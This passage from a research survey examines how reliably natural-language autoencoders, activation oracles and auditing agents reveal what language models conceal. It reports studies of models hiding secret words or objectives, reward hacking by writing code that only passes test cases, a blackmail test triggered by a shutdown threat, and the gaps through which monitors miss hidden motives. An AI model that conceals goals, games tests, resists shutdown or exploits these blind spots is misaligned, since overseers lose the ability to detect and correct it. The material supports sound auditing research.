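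The researchers also ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims made at the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the model carries real information from token to token while the verbaliser makes a fresh guess each time. The guesses aren't fully independent, though, because neighbouring activations come from nearly the same text and the same verbaliser reads them all, so a wrong guess can also recur.

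Keeping only recurring claims can also discard important information. In the case of 491 and 492, an assistant following this rule would have dropped the references to deception, because they appeared only at the answer token.

The reconstructor favours true claims only slightly and only on average, so it is not much help with individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although even a slight preference for true claims might be expected to gradually eliminate false ones.

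All of these results concern claims about the input text. Claims about the model's thinking, such as that it suspects a trick, cannot be checked against that text, and nobody knows whether they are false more or less often than claims about the text. Judges in the later studies either skip claims about the model's thinking or leave them out of the score, so the published error rates exclude the claims that auditors care about most.

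### Does training make it worse?

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that confabulation grew during training. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each description into claims and label each one as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. The model had to quote its evidence for the first two labels. They call the share of contradicted and unsupported claims the *assertion risk*.

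For the four verbalisers that Anthropic has released for open models, assertion risk ranged from 76% to 93%, and the offending claims took up more than half of the text. In one example, the source said that Jonn Hart was a stage name for Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser correctly described a sentence giving someone's real name, but the names it gave were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

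The researchers also retrained verbalisers on three open models with Anthropic's method. As reconstruction improved, assertion risk rose. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction and a "confabulation index", but half of that index measures bad writing, such as repetition and unfinished sentences. Anthropic also found that writing got worse during training, but the two studies disagree about false claims.

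| | Target models | Judge | Change in false claims during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | Claude Haiku 4.5 for the detailed analysis | Roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Rose by up to 11 percentage points |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8, with partial credit | Plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% |

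The choice of judge probably isn't the main explanation. DeepSeek found support for only about 7% of the claims from Anthropic's released verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, and Opus 4.8 gave nearly the same figure for the verbaliser that Zhang and Turner trained on the same model. Some of this agreement may be luck, because Opus gave partial credit and skipped claims it could not settle, while DeepSeek counted unsupported claims against the verbaliser.

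The target models and the amount of training differ more. The open models are much smaller than Opus 4.6, and their verbalisers reached higher reconstruction scores, about 0.75 in Lek and colleagues' reruns compared with 0.61 for Opus 4.6. If verbalisers invent more as training raises their reconstruction scores, the Opus verbaliser's training may have stopped before the increase became visible.

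A change in the mix of claims could also raise the overall rate of false claims. Suppose 64% of a verbaliser's claims about themes are true, and 24% of its claims about details. If it makes equal numbers of each, 44% of all its claims are true. If training leads it to make four claims about details for every claim about a theme, only 32% are true, even though its accuracy on each type hasn't changed.

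Some evidence suggests that descriptions do become more specific. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They measured how much better a judge did with the description of the right text than with the description of its twin. This advantage roughly doubled during training, mostly because the twin's description became more misleading and partly because the right description became more helpful. Training therefore gives the reader more information that distinguishes one text from another, but also more false claims.

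### Where the inventions come from

A verbaliser is a complete language model, so it can draw conclusions from whatever it finds in an activation. Probes and sparse autoencoders are much simpler and have less capacity to do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider such inference the most worrying way a verbaliser could be unfaithful. They also speculate that a verbaliser has less room for inference than a model answering questions about a whole transcript, because it sees only one activation.

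The starting summaries are another likely source of confabulation. Claude could read the text when it wrote them, and its prompt invited specific examples. The verbaliser was then trained to write the same summaries from a single activation, which holds few of those specifics. This warm-up probably teaches it to guess a name or quotation of the right kind, because the activation often doesn't identify the correct one.

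The timing fits this explanation. By Zhang and Turner's count, 79% of claims were already implausible at the end of the warm-up, before reinforcement learning began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also interpret their flat rate as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation. They tried to limit the bias in the summaries by using mostly ordinary text instead of chat, so that Claude would not be guessing at an AI assistant's thoughts. They did not study this carefully.

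Zhang and Turner studied this by changing what Claude wrote. In one experiment, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, and the verbaliser learned to repeat it every time. The sentence disappeared within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about an eighth of the run. In a harder version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage.

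The researchers attribute this to the 150-token limit on descriptions. A sentence that is the same in every description gives the reconstructor no information about a particular activation, so the verbaliser does better by using the space for something else.

Zhang and Turner's false summaries were much more persistent, and reinforcement learning raised the share of plausible claims only from 0.08% to 0.7%. Unlike the sentence about Carthage, these false claims varied with the text, so the reconstructor could learn to use them. For a passage about following a squat machine with manual resistance exercises, the verbaliser mentioned a book on exercise for rehabilitation. The book did not exist, but the claim still indicated that the passage was about exercise.

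The results suggest that training would probably remove a bias such as Claude attributing the same opinion or mood to every model. But if Claude tended to write that a model suspects a test whenever the text looked like an exam question, that claim would vary with the text and help the reconstructor. Training would then not penalize it, even if the target model suspected nothing. The Carthage experiments don't cover this case.

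The reconstructor can rely most on false details. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a post about experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, reports that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Yet replacing them with others of the same type lowered the reconstruction score by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by 0.07.

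Dingeto found that reconstruction depended on very few specific claims, which seems to contradict this result, but Dingeto changed one claim at a time, whereas the post changed all the specifics together. In one description, the post replaced Bing Maps with Stripe Payment and Redmond with Austin. This also changed the topic from maps to payments, so the fall in the score partly reflects the lost theme. A wrong name can still carry useful information about the topic, and several names can carry the same information, in which case changing only one makes little difference.

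### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues argue that the standard reward overlooks some true information. Anthropic's method scales every activation to length 1 and asks the reconstructor for a single best guess. Even a perfect reconstructor then has an expected error of

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\right] = 2-2\,\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

where $H$ is an activation that could have produced the description $z$, $u$ is the reconstructor's guess, and $\mu(z)$ is the average of all such activations, weighted by how likely each one is. The description affects the error only through the length of that average.

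If an activation can point north, south, east or west with equal probability, the description "east or west" is true and rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, so the expected error is 2, the same as with no description, and the verbaliser gets no reward for this information.

*Flow-NLA*, the researchers' alternative, gives the description and a noisy copy of the activation to the reconstructor, which then removes the noise. Suppose the true direction is east, and the noisy copy lies about halfway between east and north. Without a description, the reconstructor's best estimate is somewhere between the two. The description "east or west" rules out north, so the estimate moves towards east and the error falls.

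The amount of noise matters. If there is hardly any, the reconstructor can see the activation and doesn't need the description, while if there is nothing but noise, the problem goes back to guessing an average. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the error over a wide range:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert\epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the activation $h$, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy copy, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. The variable $\lambda$ is the log signal-to-noise ratio, so low values mean mostly noise. In the compass example, "east or west" now scores about $\log 2$ higher than an uninformative description, which is the information gained by halving the possibilities.

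The new reward reduced confabulation on all three models. The table gives the assertion risk for each.

| Target model | Anthropic's released verbaliser | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful. A judge who saw only the description could classify the source text and pick out its continuation with nearly the same accuracy under both methods. Predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification was a little harder with Flow-NLA on Qwen and Apertus, and a little easier on Gemma.

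It is less clear why the method works. Its reward still measures how well a description helps to predict an activation, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can favour unsupported wording. Perhaps rewarding true but partial statements weakens the verbaliser's incentive to make specific ones. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward, because the reconstructors had different warm-ups. Even in the best result, about three claims in five had no support in the text.

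### Rewarding true claims

A more direct approach is to check claims during training and reward the true ones. The post on Qwen3.6-27B did this by searching the source text for each name and number in a description. Over 800 further training steps, the share of names and numbers that matched rose from 12% to 42%, while reconstruction hardly changed. But a description can match a name and still make a false claim about it. If the text says Mike is alive, a description saying Mike is dead still gets the full reward for the name.

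*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) used a language model to fact-check verbalisers of Qwen3-8B. The fact-checker compared each description with the text so far and four sampled continuations, then scored it from 1 to 9. When this score was used as a reward throughout training, false claims fell, but mostly because the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbaliser placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the fact-checker wrote "likely university setting".

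The researchers then tried using the fact-checker for only the last 50 steps, after 500 ordinary ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The main drawback was that the verbaliser became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations.

That drawback matters for auditing because an inserted concept, like a hidden motive, is in the activation but not in the text. Lek and colleagues had avoided rewards based on the source text because they expected such rewards to steer descriptions away from information found only in activations. The fact-checker's instructions don't penalise claims about the model's inner state, but they don't reward accurate ones either. An auditor might therefore get a verbaliser that is more trustworthy about the transcript, which anyone can read, but less informative about what isn't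 in it.

### Questions invite answers

An activation oracle has to respond to a question, and it can build an invented answer around the question's wording. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, they found that this made the oracles' inventions harder to interpret than those in unprompted descriptions. In one test involving a request about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle explained the target model's response with an unrelated story about making a brand name memorable.

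Scores on their tests also moved by about 10% in either direction when they reworded a question, for example from "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" They suspect that their simple training on one narrow set of questions made both problems worse.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger effect in a small test. The researchers gave an oracle activations that included the tokens where the target model had already stated its answer, which should have made the task easy. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 of 16 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. An auditor who tried only the first wording might have concluded that the activations did not contain the answer.

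The opposite mistake is to accept an answer that doesn't depend on the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the tests on released oracles, describes an oracle that had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems. It kept giving 10 and 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8369. In another test, the target model read either a complete problem or a version with information missing, then wrote the same neutral phrase. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete, and never correctly identified what was missing when the problem was incomplete.

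Activation oracles give little indication of which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*, tested four of them on models that hid a secret word. The oracles were right between 17% and 65% of the time. When the researchers asked an oracle to rate its own confidence, the rating did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, when the secret word was "blue", an oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right answer and a wrong one.

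A better method was to ask the same question twenty times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common answer came back. For the same pair, this gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Accuracy improved, sometimes more than doubling, when the oracle scored a list of 20 possible words instead of writing freely.

Both methods have limits in a real audit. Agreement measures consistency, so an oracle that answers 10 to every sum could appear highly confident. A list of candidates helps only if it includes the correct answer, because an oracle that must choose will pick one even when all are wrong. An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no such list.

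### From guess to finding

A summariser usually receives these readouts as plain sentences, with a lucky guess worded as firmly as a well-supported observation, and it may make the wording firmer still. When Anthropic measured evaluation awareness on GPQA, a set of hard science questions used to test models, one readout mentioned an "Indian chemistry exam format". The grader did not count this as awareness. The researchers say that the main difficulty in designing the grader was separating readouts that refer directly to a benchmark or test setting from those that only describe a task's format or subject. A summariser not told to make this distinction could easily write that the model recognised it was being tested.

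Summarising many readouts can also make a rare confabulation look common. Suppose a verbaliser wrongly mentions a test in 1% of its readouts, independently each time. If an assistant reads fifty readouts from each conversation and flags the conversation when any of them mentions a test, it will flag $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 40%, of conversations in which the model did not suspect a test. The assistant might then report that the model "showed awareness of testing in 40% of conversations", and each flagged conversation would have a readout that appears to support the claim.

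By Anthropic's own figures, its verbaliser invents this theme far less often. The any-of-fifty rule flagged fewer than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai, which on the same assumption means fewer than one false mention in 5,000 readouts. The rule also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both conversations were about designing evaluations, so the readouts may have been accurate and only the conclusion wrong. An auditor with only the summary could not tell these two transcripts from ones where the model suspected a test, or from ones where the verbaliser had made the test up.

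## Omission: findings that never reach the auditor

An *omission* is a relevant finding that was available but did not reach the auditor. Unlike a false claim, it gives the auditor nothing in the report to check. Anthropic tells general readers that invented claims about a text are easy to catch because anyone can compare them with the original. A report with a serious omission, however, can read exactly like an accurate report on a model with nothing wrong.

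In its 2025 work on auditing agents, Anthropic asked, "Did our audit catch everything?" A finding can be lost at any step between the target model and the auditor, so the answer depends on all of them.

| Point of loss | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The activation does not contain the information | An experiment on the model's behaviour |
| The verbaliser does not mention it | A probe or another tool on the same activation |
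| Nobody reads the layer or token that carries it | Readouts from other layers and tokens |
| The assistant does not retrieve the evidence | A log of its searches and tool calls |
| The assistant sees the evidence but ignores or misreads it | A comparison of its conclusions with everything it saw |
| The summary drops a qualification | A comparison of the summary with its source |

All the losses described above can happen without intent, though an assistant could also withhold a finding deliberately. Researchers can test the whole chain at once by planting a known fact in the evidence and checking whether it reaches the auditor.

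Small losses at each step can add up to a large one. If each of the six steps independently passes on 80% of relevant findings, only $0.8^6$, or about 26%, will reach the auditor. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the model has a hidden flaw, and that such a flaw would produce one relevant finding. After a clean report, the auditor should still put the chance of a flaw at about 42%, even if the chain never raises a false alarm.

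### Information that the activation lacks

A verbaliser can't report what an activation doesn't contain. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that this limited one of their tests, which asked whether a misleading hint had caused a model's mistake. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they repeated that question without the hint. They counted the hint as the cause if the model now answered correctly, but not if it gave the same wrong answer.

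A judge then tried to tell the two cases apart from a description of the activation at the last square. Its scores stopped improving after 100 of 500 training steps, and no change to the verbaliser's design helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They infer this from the flat scores and did not measure it directly. If they are right, an auditor who wants to know whether a hint mattered should remove the hint and rerun the model, as the researchers did to get their answer key.

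### What the verbaliser leaves out

A description is much shorter than the activation it describes, so it has to omit some information. Anthropic's verbalisers leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows how much of that remainder would matter to an auditor.

Training can remove information that auditors need from descriptions of a model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B hard mathematics problems to answer immediately, with no written working, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned a plausible technique, such as "using Vieta's formula". The descriptions improved on this test early in training and then got worse, while reconstruction of the activations continued to improve. The same happened when they looked for clues to a book's historical period. They think training may replace content useful to an auditor with content more useful for rebuilding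 the activation.

Stopping the training early would not solve this, because the verbaliser kept getting better at naming secret words and at noticing concepts that the researchers had inserted. An early stop would protect the other abilities but lose the later gains in these two.

An oracle can also learn to overlook a particular concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports an experiment with copies of Qwen3-8B that played Taboo with a secret word such as "leaf" or "moon". The researchers trained a separate oracle on the activations of each copy. In the clearest case, oracles trained on a copy with the same secret were the worst at naming it. They named the word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original model.

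Probes could still recover the word from the oracle's internal states, and removing the fine-tuning from a few middle layers made the oracle more likely to say it. The oracle often gave a different word with confidence. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" strongly favoured "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" favoured "leaf". The effect was smaller with models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

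One possible explanation is that the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training, so it never helped the oracle choose between answers. Zhang and Turner's sentence about Carthage disappeared from descriptions for a similar reason. If so, a motive that influences everything a model does might be especially easy for a specialist oracle to miss.

Auditors may therefore do better with a tool trained on the original model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied Anthropic's released verbalisers, without further training, to twelve fine-tuned models that concealed a secret word. The word appeared in the readouts at 14% to 27% of token positions. Where the text was identical for models with different secrets, another model's word appeared at most 2.8% of the time, so the text alone does not explain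 the results.

### Information that may not fit into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a more basic worry, which they call speculative, that some information in an activation may have a form that a language model cannot express. Their example is a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, even though tools that analyse its mechanisms can detect it. A verbaliser copied from that model might be unable to describe it either.

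There is some evidence that training can overcome such limits. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of an essay's writer, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. Under almost every wording of the question, the model did better with a verbaliser's descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. The verbaliser was built from Qwen3-8B, yet it put into words something that Qwen3-8B could not report when asked. But languages, ages and periods all have ordinary names, and a model may also use concepts for which people have no word.

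Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that this limit does not seem to have hindered their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because they would have missed any finding that was never put into words unless another method had caught it. A poor test score doesn't show whether a verbaliser left something out, either. When their verbaliser for Opus 4.6 gained only three points on a classification test during training, they listed three possible reasons: the activation lacked the information, the test was noisy, or even a perfect verbaliser would have struggled to express it.

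### Reading the wrong layer or token

Information that is easy to put into words at one layer may be missing from the readouts at another. In the auditing game, the later-layer verbalisers that missed the hidden motive still often mentioned the target's individual quirks. An auditor with only those readouts would have seen the quirks but not the motive that explained them.

A verbaliser sometimes does better with activations from layers other than the one it was trained on. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbaliser on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but for six secret words it did better with activations from earlier layers. When they gave a verbaliser 28 layers at once, it named those words more often and did about as well or better on their other tests.

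The choice of token matters at least as much. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million readouts, one for every token in four collections of transcripts, and had another model judge whether each readout mentioned the threat an auditor would be looking for. In three of the collections, only about 1% to 30% of the readouts did. The threats included *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model processes. Readouts at tokens inside the injected instructions mentioned the threat 13 to 66 times as often as readouts elsewhere.

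An auditor who knows where to look can therefore save a lot of work. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple classifier to choose tokens by their place in the conversation, such as whether they belonged to the user's message or to the markers between turns. In those three collections, reading the top 5% of tokens was about 96% as likely to turn up a relevant readout as reading all of them. However, each collection puts its threat in a fixed part of the conversation, and the classifier learned from labelled examples of that same threat, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

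One way to cover a long transcript with less compute is to average the activations from neighbouring tokens and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helps with information that persists across a passage. When Qwen3-8B had made up a record because a tool was broken, averaging made the descriptions more likely to reveal this, until the averaging window grew wider than the made-up passage. Secret words, which appeared mostly at the start of the model's turn, became harder to find with every increase in the window.

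### Fifty tokens from each response

Anthropic's measurements of evaluation awareness depend heavily on which tokens the researchers read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their any-of-fifty rule to 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They treated the 4% rate from Claude Code conversations as a rough noise floor. The readouts indicated awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

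The researchers tested the measure by adding a vector that pushed the model's activations towards their state when a prompt says the model is being tested. The readouts then indicated awareness more often on all six evaluations they tried, and less often when they pushed the activations the other way. When they made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, the measured rate fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

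In the simulated blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it tries blackmail. This was the only evaluation on which the model wrote that it suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, but the readouts indicated awareness of being tested less often than the visible text did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the model mentioned its suspicion in only a small part of them. Suppose that 20 tokens in a response of 5,000 would produce a readout that mentions a test. The chance that 50 random tokens include at least one of them is

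$$1-\left(1-\frac{20}{5000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.18$$

If every response in an evaluation were like this one, the researchers would flag only about 18% of them, and an auditor might conclude that the model rarely suspected anything. Reading 700 tokens would raise the chance of flagging a response to about 95%, but would produce around 350,000 tokens of description for a single response.

Spacing the 50 tokens evenly would hardly help. If the 20 relevant tokens were consecutive, reading every hundredth token would catch one of them only 20% of the time.

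Response length can also distort comparisons, the use the researchers recommend for these figures. In a 500-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of the same 20 tokens nearly 90% of the time. An evaluation with short answers could therefore seem to arouse much more suspicion than one with long answers, even if the model was equally suspicious in both.

Sampling does not fully explain the omission. When the researchers looked at tokens right next to the words in which the model voiced its suspicion, the suspicion was missing from those readouts too, so reading every token might not have revealed it. Nobody has explained why.

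The blackmail test was the only evaluation where the model voiced its suspicion often enough to provide much of a check on the readouts, and the readouts missed many cases that anyone could have found by reading the transcript. The low figures for the other 15 evaluations may therefore also be underestimates, and they cannot show that the model was unsuspecting.

### Searching in the wrong place

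An assistant with access to the evidence still has to look for it. Anthropic's 2025 investigator agent could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic tested it on the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models. Three of the four human teams that had investigated this model found its hidden objective, but the agent succeeded in only 13% of runs. It tended to stick to an early hypothesis.

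Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. This is a smaller gain than independent runs would give. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time. Either the agents tended to miss the same things, or the combining agent sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones.

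Anthropic built a different agent to look for any kind of worrying behaviour, and it found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had trained into test models. It did so by producing many possibly worrying transcripts for a person to review, so it saves less labour than intended.

In the 2026 version of the auditing game, agents with access to more data won less often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let some agents search only the target's pretraining documents, which included material about the fictional Oxford paper, and let others also search data from later stages of training. Many of the agents with only pretraining documents searched for "reward model" and found the relevant documents almost at once. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that misalignment must come from later training and mostly searched there.

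Natural-language autoencoders helped agents that had all the training data and agents that had none. They didn't help agents that had only the pretraining documents, because those agents could already find the answer by searching. Anthropic reports that agents with no access to training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs with a natural-language autoencoder and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Even with the autoencoder, these agents missed the motive in at least 85% of runs.

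The verbaliser probably did not cause all of those failures. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried it on nine prompts, the readouts sometimes mentioned the Oxford study directly, even when the prompt was a generic question about hidden goals. Successful agents usually got the model to show a quirk, such as chocolate in a recipe, and then read the activations across the response. They most often found the motive at the token that opens the assistant's turn. An agent that read other tokens, or did not ask for a recipe, could easily have missed it.

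### Evidence that does not help the agent

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a tool works but the agent using it does not benefit. Each of its 56 target models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous criterion, since an auditor would still have to work out which guess to believe.

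Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by running each one on a target model and having a language model judge whether the output would identify the hidden behaviour. They found that tools which reliably produced identifying evidence often failed to improve the agent's results, and they call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

Part of the gap arises because agents don't use the tools they have. One tool let the agent give the target raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. The agent never called it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, and overall the tool made no difference to the success rate. When the researchers had another model generate a varied set of texts for the tool and return all the results, success rose to 58%, compared with 35.5% for an agent that could only chat. An auditor could use a log of tool calls to see when an agent left a tool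 unused, without relying on the agent's own account.

Tools can also lead an agent to miss things it would have found without them. Some agents received summaries of transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that probes models in a wide range of scenarios. These agents became much better at spotting a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, finding it in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without the summaries. But they found a model's concealed concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents without the summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

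Sometimes the agent had the right evidence and misunderstood it. One target became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this plainly, but agents took it for flattery and reported the wrong behaviour. Another target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, yet agents asked generic questions about coding and never tested for cheating. An auditor reading either report would have had no reason to think that the agent had the right evidence.

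Tools that read or altered the target's internals gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents describing their behaviour and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by nearly four points. In one case where the tools helped, the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle.

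Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current agents, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. A stronger agent would probably call its tools more often and misread their results less. But it would still have to choose between hypotheses, and a vivid but irrelevant readout could mislead it.

### Dropped qualifications

A finding can be reported accurately at every earlier step and still lose its meaning in the final summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this problem in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten language models. They counted three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general; changing a result from the past tense to the present; and turning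 a description into a recommendation.

The summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing such a broad conclusion as the abstracts themselves. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. For full medical articles, the odds were nearly five times as high for language models as for human experts summarising the same articles, but this comparison did not include Claude.

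An instruction to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. Reducing the randomness in a model's word choice helped. The odds were 76% lower at the lowest setting than at a typical one.

Peters and Chin-Yee's percentages can't serve as estimates for an auditing assistant. The models are old now, a scientific abstract is not a set of readouts, and the study judged only whether a broader conclusion went beyond the source, not whether it was justified. But the same three changes could easily affect the measurements of evaluation awareness. On 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, at least one of fifty sampled readouts from Claude Opus 4.6 referred to a test. An assistant might shorten this to "Claude Opus 4.6 recognises when it is being tested", losing both the percentage and the past tense, and then add that auditors should disregard its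 benchmark results. The auditor would not learn that none of the sampled readouts referred to a test on the other 74% of problems, or that the researchers who made the measurements had advised against treating the figure as a measure of the model's beliefs.

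## Whether a report rests on the internal evidence it cites

An assistant can quote its readouts accurately and keep every qualification without having based its conclusion on them. For example, it might read a transcript of a contrived scenario with an obvious trap, decide that the target model probably suspected a test, and then cite a readout that mentions testing. If no readout had mentioned testing, it would have drawn the same conclusion and cited something else. The auditor would think that the transcript and the internal evidence agreed, when the assistant had relied on the transcript alone.

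Readouts give a conclusion *evidential support* only if different readouts would have led to a different conclusion. A lack of support differs from confabulation because the cited readout is real and may even be correct, so checking the citations won't reveal it. Testing for support requires removing the readouts, scrambling them or swapping in readouts from another case, then running the assistant again. If an assistant reports suspicion in 80% of conversations with the right readouts and in 78% with readouts from unrelated conversations, its reports barely depend on the readouts.

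An assistant that believed every readout would pass this test, even though it would be wrong whenever the readouts were wrong. Researchers therefore also measure whether internal evidence makes the assistant more accurate than a *transcript-only baseline*, an assistant that sees only the target model's visible text.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

The same doubt applies to verbalisers. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first circulated in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information *privileged* if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They tested two methods. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a model that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbaliser to answer questions about all the activations from one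 layer, much as an activation oracle does.

In a standard test of these methods, the target model reads a text that mentions a country, such as the United States, and the verbaliser has to name that country's currency. Li and colleagues gave the same language model only the text and the question, without the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline was right 64% of the time, compared with 64% for LIT and 38% for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A good score on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser has conveyed anything that couldn't be worked out from the text.

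They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from activations, and had a language model answer the questions from that reconstruction. This two-step method did about as well as LIT on most questions. The result shows only that verbalisers could succeed by recovering the text and answering from their own knowledge.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people to separate its knowledge from the verbaliser's. LIT named a person's country correctly 72% of the time when the facts fitted the associations of the person's name. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and the verbaliser's answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned. Both methods scored zero when the countries, foods and sports were also made up.

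The reverse experiment is more worrying for auditors. A verbaliser that had learned the made-up facts was given activations from a target that had not. LIT still produced the "right" favourite food 45% of the time and the "right" country 12% of the time. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful verbaliser would not have reported facts the target had never learned.

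Later work shows verbalisers can do better than this. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on more varied tasks, and the oracles recovered biographical facts that existed only in a fine-tuned target model's weights. Torrielli and colleagues found secret words in readouts of identical text, and these are also hard to explain as guesses from the text.

Even so, a particular answer may not depend on the activations at all. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which an oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but only about 5% remained after the researchers excluded cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack at the same words for a different reason. In 15 such cases,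 whenever the oracle correctly changed its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before the passage it was reading.

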